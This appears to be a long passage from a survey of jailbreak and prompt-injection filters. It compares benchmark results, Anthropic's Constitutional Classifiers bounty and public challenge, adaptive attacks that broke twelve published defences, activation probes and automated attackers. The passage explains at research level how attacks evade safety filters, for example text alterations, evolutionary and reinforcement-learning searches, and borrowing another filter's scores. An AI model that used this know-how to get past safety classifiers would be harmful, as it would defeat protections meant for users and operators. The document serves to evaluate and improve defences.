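The filters that did best on unaltered text were among the worst on altered text. Unlike them, Protect AI's second version was little affected by the alterations on average, but it missed 16% of unaltered injections, far more than Meta's or Vijil's filter. One of the twelve alterations got every prompt past every filter.

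The columns for injections are not exactly comparable. The percentages for unaltered injections correspond to whole numbers out of 650, the size of the collection before the researchers removed the jailbreaks, while the later figures use the remaining 476 prompts. This could affect the smaller differences, such as Protect AI's rise from 16% to 20%, but hardly the large ones.

Hackett and colleagues also tried eight slower methods that search for a successful change to each prompt. These only slightly increased the share of jailbreaks that Azure's filter missed, from 10% with unaltered text to 13% on average. The filter missed 63% of the injections.

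Azure reports only whether it has detected an attack, which makes such a search harder. The researchers therefore guided the search using confidence scores from the second version of Protect AI's open filter. Averaged over the eight methods, this raised the share of injections that Azure missed from about 64% to 70%. For jailbreaks, the share rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, or about one more prompt out of 78. Keeping a filter's scores secret therefore gives some protection, but an attacker can partly make up for the missing scores by using those from another company's filter.

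The study did not test harmless messages, so it cannot show which filter would work best in practice. This matters most for Meta's Prompt Guard, which let through only 2.8% of injections in the slower attacks. Hackett and colleagues called this the strongest result, but they counted either of the model's two attack labels as a detection. If the model flags many ordinary messages, attackers will find it harder to write a prompt that gets past it.

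The researchers also acknowledge that an altered prompt may no longer work on the model. In one of their published examples, the alteration removed the word that made the request sensitive. It is unclear whether a filter that accepts such a prompt has made a mistake. The researchers checked that altered prompts still worked but called for more rigorous measurements.

The researchers disclosed the weaknesses to the filters' developers between February 2024 and April 2025, so some of the products may have changed since the tests.

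### False positives and missing categories

*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, uses both harmful and harmless requests. Its computer security section covers five kinds of request, including help with malware and phishing. The ranges below show each filter's lowest and highest results.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0–1.1% | 0% |
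| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0–0.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 58.6–62.5% | 59.8–62.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 63.2–82.8% | 0–0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4–87.4% | 0.1–1.9% |
| LLM Guard | 86.1–98.0% | 1.6–32.2% |

For each filter here, the benchmark reports identical results for the same two of the five kinds of request, so one set may be a copying error.

Azure Content Safety caught almost nothing, probably because it was designed to detect other kinds of content. Hackett and colleagues describe it as a set of classifiers for content such as hate speech and violence, which Microsoft offers alongside Prompt Shield, and a polite request for malware contains neither. Its false-positive rate of zero is also uninformative, since a filter that never flags anything would have the same rate.

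The smaller Llama Guard 3 had the opposite problem. It flagged about 60% of harmful requests and about 60% of harmless ones, so it did no better than flagging messages at random. Without the false-positive rates in the last column, it would have looked nearly as good as the larger version, which flagged few harmless requests but still missed between a sixth and more than a third of the harmful ones.

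LLM Guard, an open-source filter, caught the most, but on one kind of request it flagged nearly a third of the harmless messages. The benchmark also included jailbreaks optimised to evade the filters, which succeeded against LLM Guard between 6% and 48% of the time, depending on the kind of request.

A filter's effect can also depend on the model it protects. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested prompt injections hidden in the descriptions of software tools, and added filters based on Llama Guard to two models. The attack success rate fell by 15.3% on GPT-4o but rose on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that the filter's instructions interfered with Gemini's own refusals, but they did not isolate the cause.

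### When sellers test one another

Most recent comparisons that include several commercial filters come from companies that sell one, and the company's own product usually wins. Alice (2025) tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts and reported the highest precision for its own, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. NeuralTrust claims that its detection rate for jailbreaks is 59 percentage points higher than Azure's at the same false-positive rate.

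GuardionAI publishes a ranking of prompt-injection filters, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. GuardionAI's own filter caught 84.6% of attacks, compared with 27.9% for Azure Prompt Shield, 10.7% for Google's Model Armor and 5.7% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. But it also flagged 16.3% of harmless inputs, compared with 2.4% for Azure, 4.7% for Google and 0.3% for Amazon. The companies had made very different trade-offs between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, so readers cannot tell from the detection rates alone which filter is better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary messages.

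A product's measured detection rate depends just as much on the collection of attacks used in the test. Azure Prompt Shield caught 27.9% in GuardionAI's test and 59% of the unaltered injections in Hackett's. A buyer's own traffic would probably produce a different rate from either test.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) argue in *Gate AI* that comparisons of detectors are often flawed because sellers adjust the threshold separately for each dataset and do not disclose the false-positive rate at which they measured detection. The researchers, who work for Constellation Network, tested their own detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks and tried to compare it with others at equal false-positive rates.

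Their main competitor was Lakera, which advertises a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to *Gate AI*, Lakera measured this on an internal benchmark after tuning the filter for each customer, so a new customer should not expect that rate immediately. Lakera also runs a public ranking of prompt-injection filters and keeps the test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts favour Lakera's product.

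Constellation's comparison has its own bias. It took the results for Lakera's filter from earlier studies instead of retesting it. It scored its own detector by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a detector on four fifths of the samples and tests it on the rest. Constellation's detector had therefore seen examples from the same benchmarks, an advantage that Lakera's may not have had. Goehausen and Sousa ran a second version that kept near-duplicates together to measure how much overlap between training and test samples had helped.

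Neither Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall nor Cisco AI Defense appears to have had a public independent test. Cisco advertises outside assessments of other security products, including an assessment by the testing company SE Labs of a system that controls access to company networks. A testing laboratory may have assessed AI Defense in a report that only paying customers can read. Unless such a report exists, the evidence for how well the firewall works comes from the companies that sold it.

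## 2025: classifiers trained on written rules, and twelve defences retested

In January 2025, Anthropic published the design and test results of Constitutional Classifiers, a filter for its Claude models. The filter covered only a narrow set of harms, such as help with making chemical weapons. It had withstood a two-month programme that offered outsiders bounties to break it, but in February a team in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

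In October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested twelve other defences, choosing attacks to suit each one. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against the new attacks, most had rates above 90%.

### Written rules and two classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they wanted to stop people without scientific training from making chemical weapons. Such a person would need help with many steps and could not check the answers, so a jailbreak that worked on one question in ten would be of little use. The paper therefore defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that reliably obtains detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

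Their method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid help with producing restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some as known kinds of jailbreak. To cover a new harm, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

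Adding examples from the harmless categories improved detection by more than 40%, because the researchers choose a classifier's threshold by limiting how many harmless messages it may flag. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a more lenient threshold, so it misses more attacks.

The input classifier checks the whole prompt. It blocks harmful requests and attempts to set up a code with the model, since the output classifier might miss harmful content in a coded answer. After each token the model generates, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold.

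In training, each example answer of T tokens has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. Training minimises

λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k from 1 to T,

where p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The researchers include it, with weight λ, to reduce overfitting.

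When the classifier is in use, the system ends an answer as soon as one estimate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive tokens would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the system stops at the third token, regardless of the fourth estimate. Training therefore gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. Using the highest estimate from the start could have made training unstable, because only one token in each answer would have received a correction.

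When the output classifier stops an answer, the user has already seen the beginning of it. Sharma and colleagues cut off responses to 10,000 attacks at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 1.17% of the attacks, the part the user would have seen was harmful.

### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic ran the bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on hours reported by participants, who may have overstated them.

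An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, though the best participant reached six across several reports.

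One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Leaving this report out is reasonable when judging the classifier, but a real attacker could also have used the error. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme, which may be the one in this report or the one that won the public challenge.

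The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues therefore believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's answers.

Willison was disappointed that the programme counted only universal jailbreaks as success, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The results give his objection some support, since participants obtained answers to every question at the half-detail standard, with more than 30 successful reports on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

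The prototype was also far too strict to sell. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### A version with fewer refusals

For the second version, the researchers trained smaller classifiers on more data and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from training, from 86% to 4.4%.

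The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, but an increase of that size would mean 3,800 more refusals per 1,000,000 conversations.

The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7%. In the sample of traffic used for this estimate, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607, so about 97% of the text they processed was input.

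Chemists would notice the extra refusals more than other users would. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of users' chemistry questions. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of detection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

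The bounty programme tested the strict prototype, which people attacked for two months, while the low refusal rate came from the more practical version, which had faced only automated tests. The researchers also trained an improved version on the prototype's rules. It refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did better than the prototype on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. However, this last test was static, because participants had written those prompts to attack the prototype.

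### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system. The same number passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who did not pass it.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Anthropic added cash prizes on 5 February, and four participants or teams passed all eight on the last two days of the challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case and two used several separate jailbreaks. They shared $55,000. Anthropic called one jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for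 the last question, parts of the answer in the prompt.

Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. These are fair points, but real attackers have more than a week, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

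Anthropic later used the method with Claude Opus 4. According to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company opened another bounty programme for that system in May 2025 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums. The first output classifier judged answers without seeing the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version that addresses this weakness.

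### Four ways to search for an attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most researchers still tested defences with old prompts or with standard attacks not adapted to the defence. The team retested twelve published defences, choosing for each the attacks it thought most likely to work.

The researchers used four search methods. Gradient search uses the model's weights to choose replacement tokens, as GCG does. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which receives the defended system's replies and learns to write prompts that score well. In evolutionary search, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results, with up to 800 queries per task. For human red teaming, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

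Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety instruction found by gradient search. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Four others are separate filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Google's commercial Model Armor.

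The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, an injected instruction probably caused it.

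Most of the prompt-injection tests in the table used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker tries to make it do something else. The rows marked "static" compare AgentDojo's standard attack with the evolutionary search, both on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rows marked "published" give the defence's original result, as Nasr and colleagues report it. The static tests did not cover RPO, Circuit Breakers or StruQ.

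| Type of defence | Defence | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 28% (static) | 99% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% (static) | 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | no static test | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | no static test | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | no static test | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% (published) | 96% |
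| Filter | Protect AI | 15% (static) | 90% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard 2 | 26% (static) | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% (static) | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% (static) | 90% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | near-zero misses (published) | over 80% |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% (static) | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel differs slightly from the others because it measures the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted done. This was about as high as with no defence.

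Adaptive attacks were much more effective against two of the defences than earlier attacks had been. Best-of-N had succeeded on only 52% of requests to a model with circuit breakers, while reinforcement learning reached 100%. Simple alterations to the text had hardly affected Protect AI's second filter, but the evolutionary search evaded it and got the agent to carry out the injected instruction in 90% of cases.

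### What the static tests missed

The choice of model can make a weak defence look strong. With no defence, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini, so any defence tested only with that attack on GPT-5 Mini would have scored perfectly. On Gemini, Spotlighting and Model Armor lowered the static attack's success rate by only two percentage points.

The evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of tasks against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, 47% against the model with Spotlighting and 49% against it with PIGuard. This result suggests that added instructions sometimes helped, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that they gave no improvement over an undefended model. However, the search's results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expected the search to defeat GPT-5 Mini as well with a larger budget.

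PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it made the agent much less useful. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. It completed 72% with Prompt Guard 2, but that filter stopped very few adaptive attacks.

Human competitors and the evolutionary search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The competitors as a group succeeded in every case, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the group, because it counts a case as broken if any competitor succeeded. Three competitors attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

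### Comparing the tests

Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defences, so there is no direct comparison. The tests also differed in almost every respect.

| | Bounty programme | Public challenge | Twelve defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | 339 participants | Software, and more than 500 people |
| Access | Messages and replies, with a description of the system | Messages and replies, with automatic grading | Ranged from replies only to the model's weights, often with a filter's scores |
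| Effort | About 4,700 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours in a week | Large amounts of computing, plus the competition |
| Limit on tries | Usually one resubmission after feedback | The week itself | 800 queries per task for evolutionary search |
| Harms | Ten questions about weapons of mass destruction | Eight questions about chemical weapons | Many kinds of harmful request and prompt injection |
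| Success | One method that works on all ten questions | One method that works on all eight questions | Each request or task counted separately |

The definition of success makes the largest difference. If the bounty programme had counted one success by anyone as enough, as the 29-case comparison did, the attack success rate would have been 100%, because participants had obtained an answer with at least half the detail to each of the ten questions. Conversely, Nasr and colleagues did not report whether any single prompt worked on most tasks, so some of the twelve defences might have passed Anthropic's test.

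The narrow set of harms also helped Anthropic. Few customers ask about nerve agents, so a filter can block the subject strictly without affecting most customers. A prompt-injection filter has a harder task, because an injected instruction can look like an ordinary office note about a calendar or a mailing list. The success of Constitutional Classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose AI firewall could do as well.

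Anthropic's attackers had less technical help than those in Nasr's study, where the reinforcement-learning attacker received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked, and the evolutionary search received the filters' confidence scores. Anthropic's bounty participants learned how the system was built, but the feedback on their reports showed only which answers had met the half-detail standard. But people were the strongest attackers in Nasr's study, so thousands of hours of human effort were a demanding test.

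The reduction from 86% to 4.4% is less convincing because nobody adjusted the test prompts after seeing what this version blocked, although some had been designed to get past classifiers.

### Is a breakable defence still useful?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a security test should assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. Many developers build defences using known attacks and then test them on similar attacks, a mistake familiar from research on adversarial examples.

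Their argument also applies to tests that stop too early. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which an attacker model changes its approach after seeing the defender's responses. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, before it had seen any response, the attack success rate was 0% to 1%.

Even a strong adaptive test cannot prove that a defence works, because whether the defence breaks depends on how hard the testers try. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating the new attacks as a fixed set to defend against, which would repeat the mistake made with earlier attacks.

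Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied only whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break. A defender could reply that a defence is still worth having if it makes attacks harder. The researchers partly agree that filters help, since they stop some unsophisticated attackers, but call them "useful—but limited". Anthropic accepts that its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but believes the remaining ones take "far more effort" to find.

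Sharma and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with a simple model. Suppose a dangerous project has N steps, and a person completes each with a 95% chance given a fully detailed answer or a 50% chance given a partial one. Based on the best bounty participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

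0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a project with 50 steps, the chance of completing every step falls from about 8% without the classifiers to about 0.0002% with them. For a project with five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The researchers stress that this is an illustration. In reality, someone who fails at a step can often ask again, and anyone with a universal jailbreak would have a 95% chance of success at every step.

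The extra effort also has to be large enough to deter attackers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful evolutionary search took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. At one cent per query, the cost would rise from 13 cents to 46 cents. The medians understate the effort PIGuard added because they leave out tasks on which the search failed, but such a low cost would probably not deter anyone who could automate the attack.

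In a more favourable example from the competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. But on five of six models, the share was higher with Prompt Guard 2 than without it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the participants' skill or practice probably also affected these figures.

Making attacks harder is most useful when an attacker needs many successes and the operator can respond to failed attempts. Both may be true when someone seeks help with a long weapons project through a monitored account. They are less likely to be true of prompt injection, where one hidden instruction may be enough to make an agent send private data to the attacker. The attacker can also practise on his own copy of the agent, if one is available, before sending anything to the victim.

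A company can combine several defences so that an attacker has to defeat them all. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, from FAR.AI, describes attacks on a layered system that FAR.AI researchers built and tested with the UK AI Security Institute. The layers gave significant protection against conventional attacks but did not stop everything. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

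Anthropic's claim about effort is plausible, but its tests did not measure the difference directly. To do that, Anthropic would have had to give similar participants the same questions with the classifiers switched off and record how long they took. The 86% success rate of automated jailbreaks on the unguarded model suggests that those participants would have finished much sooner.

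## 2026: detectors inside the model, attackers that learn, and filters for agents

Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 because separate models checked every prompt and answer. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described cheaper detectors that use numbers the guarded model has already computed. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that had succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers. Companies were also connecting models to email, files and other software, where a filter on chat messages covers only part of the model's activity.

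### Reading the model's internal activity

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for every token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings in probes that now guard the public versions of Gemini.

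The simplest probe gives a prompt of n tokens the score

(1/n) Σ w · x_j, summed over j from 1 to n,

where x_j holds the activations for token j at one layer near the middle of the model, and w holds weights learned from labelled examples. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

Gemini already computes x_j to answer, so the probe adds only its own small calculation. A second language model would have to read the whole prompt again, and one as capable as Gemini could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models in their comparison.

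However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations. Google can put a probe in Gemini, and a company can put one in an open model that it hosts. A firewall seller protecting another company's closed model receives only text, so it still needs a separate classifier or guard model.

### Why long prompts caused errors

Averaging token scores works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long document. Suppose each token of a 50-token request scores 8. If someone adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average for the whole prompt falls to almost −1. A probe with a threshold of zero would catch the request on its own but miss it when the code is added.

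Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens behave independently, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering the probe.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest average. One stray token is less likely to cause an alarm, and text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the result. The table compares this probe with three others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

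| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest token scores | 0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
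| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers trained these four probes only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The paper's text says that the ordinary attention probe flagged too many long prompts, but in its results that probe flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.

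The selected probe solved most of the problem with length but still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten ones. On a collection of existing jailbreaks, it missed 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%. A detector can therefore look stronger or weaker than a language model depending on which attacks the testers choose.

Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten attacks "adaptive red teaming", but the test was static by the usual definition because Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into a story once, without adjusting it to get past the probe. An earlier version that revised its prompts after feedback, as PAIR does, was not significantly better. An attacker who kept revising a prompt until it passed might still do better than these figures suggest. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

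The paper's main ranking also obscures many missed attacks, because its overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. On this measure, the selected probe scored 2.64%, Flash 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The paper says in one place that a probe outperformed all the language models, but its results put Flash and Pro ahead of every probe. Elsewhere it calls their performance "comparable", which is fairer.

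Giving so much weight to false alarms makes sense for a service as large as Gemini. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms for every million such prompts.

### A second model for the difficult cases

A probe takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every prompt and use a language model only for the ones the probe can't classify clearly. The system allows a prompt that scores below a lower threshold, blocks one that scores above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to the language model.

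In Google's tests, sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper version, which cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash, also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars overlapped at most settings, so the evidence that the combination saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Prompts that the probe scores very low never reach Flash, so an attacker who can get such a score for a harmful prompt only has to get past the probe.

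Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines probes with a similar series of checks, in which the most compute-intensive classifier examines only content that an earlier stage has flagged. This can reduce refusals as well as compute. Suppose the first stage flags 40,000 of 1,000,000 harmless messages (4%) and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those. The system then blocks only 800. But an attack has to get past only one of the two stages. If the stages catch 95% and 90% of attacks, and their errors are independent, the system blocks 85.5%.

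The system also adds an "exchange classifier", which reads an answer together with the conversation that produced it. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 read only the answer, and attackers had exploited this to disguise harmful answers. For example, "use the second one, and keep it cold" means little by itself, but the question may show that it concerns a chemical weapon.

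OpenAI has also described a layered system. Its first tier, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites, is a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so a simple model can check the topic and leave the purpose to a later stage.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that its system is robust and cheap enough for commercial use, with few false positives. Anthropic built and tested the system, so that conclusion needs outside confirmation. The paper suggests that developers could improve the system by letting the classifiers influence which tokens the model picks, or by training the model not to disguise its answers.

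### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs people to break developers' safeguards and then helps the developers repair them. Its results are useful because the testers do not sell the products and try to adapt their attacks to each one. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time these testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

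In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that for some models the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. This is a 42-fold increase and may be the same comparison. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

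Companies should therefore not assume that a model with strong protection against biological misuse will resist requests for phishing or defamation equally well.

Davies also compared models' general capability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. He credited the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards. The weak correlation is further evidence against Robust Intelligence's 2023 claim that more capable models are easier to break, but it also does not support the expectation that more capable models will become safe without that investment.

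The UK AI Security Institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Seven hours is less than a working day for an expert. The delay matters more to attackers without that expertise, who would presumably need longer, but the institute's figures do not measure how much longer.

The hours experts needed to find a jailbreak also became a less reliable guide to a defense's strength once software could do the work. In February 2026, the institute announced a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks. The attacker needed no access to the model's weights or the filter's scores, and saw only whether each input was blocked. The institute believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

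Many commercial filters reveal the same information whenever they refuse a message. Hackett and colleagues had found that hiding a filter's confidence scores gave it some protection, but the institute's result shows that hiding them is not enough. However, an attacker who learns from blocked inputs must trigger many blocks, which an operator can notice.

### Attackers that learn during the attack

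In earlier automated attacks such as TAP, the attacker model received feedback on its failed prompts, but its weights didn't change. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker whose weights change during the attack and are reset for each forbidden request. The attacker only needs to send messages to the target and read its replies. They compared it with a version that doesn't learn, and allowed both 120 prompts per request.

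Learning raised the average success rate on HarmBench requests from 55.9% to 72.4%. The table gives the average for each target over three versions of the attacker.

| Target model | TAP | 120 prompts without learning | 120 prompts with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

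The last two columns are the fair comparison, because the attacker and the number of prompts were the same. Learning helped in all twelve combinations of attacker and target, by between 9 and 23 percentage points. TAP's low scores are weaker evidence, since its success depends heavily on which model evaluates its prompts.

Some of the gain may come from fooling the judge. The attacker was trained partly on scores from HarmBench's classifier, which also helped decide which attacks had succeeded, so it could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. A human review of a sample of the answers judged successful could show how much this mattered.

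The equal budget also counts only prompts, not the extra computing needed to update the attacker's weights, although the attacker was fairly small, at 7 billion parameters. An operator could notice 120 attempts at the same forbidden request, but could not count on an attacker repeating earlier wordings.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced UniAttack in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*. UniAttack does its preparation in advance and does not learn from the target during the attack. It needed an average of 1.01 to 2.81 queries to find a weakness in the eight models tested. For each successful attack, it used 0.03% to 4.96% as many tokens as the methods it was compared with.

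The researchers report that UniAttack's success rate on models with several layers of defence was between 64.63% and 248.82% higher than those of the other methods. These are relative increases, so a 248.82% increase could mean a rise from 20% to about 70%, or from 2% to about 7%.

Monitoring an account for repeated attempts should help a firewall stop an attacker that needs 120 tries, but it will do little against one that needs two or three. To stop the second attacker, the filter has to recognise the prompt the first time.

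### Combining chat filters

If every filter misses some attacks, an operator can combine several. In CASCADE, Luo and Han compared combinations of filters that check the prompt, change it or check the answer. They measured how much each combination lowered the success rates of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and how it affected the quality of other models' answers to ordinary questions. They then tested three recommended combinations on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones.

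| Combination | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless prompts refused by newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 7.6–8.0% |
| Two input filters, two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | none | 1.2% |

The reductions in attack success are relative, so a 97.4% reduction would lower a 60% success rate to about 1.6%. On the newer models, the three combinations still cut attack success by between 84.8% and 100%. Without a filter, those models refused none of the 250 harmless prompts.

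Each extra filter added less protection than its own score would suggest. Used alone as input filters, Meta's Prompt Guard cut attack success by 54.0%, a 20-billion-parameter guard model by 70.1%, and WildGuard, another guard model, by 79.9%. If the three had missed attacks independently, about 2.8% of the originally successful attacks would have got past all of them. In the test 5.8% did, which suggests the filters tended to miss the same attacks.

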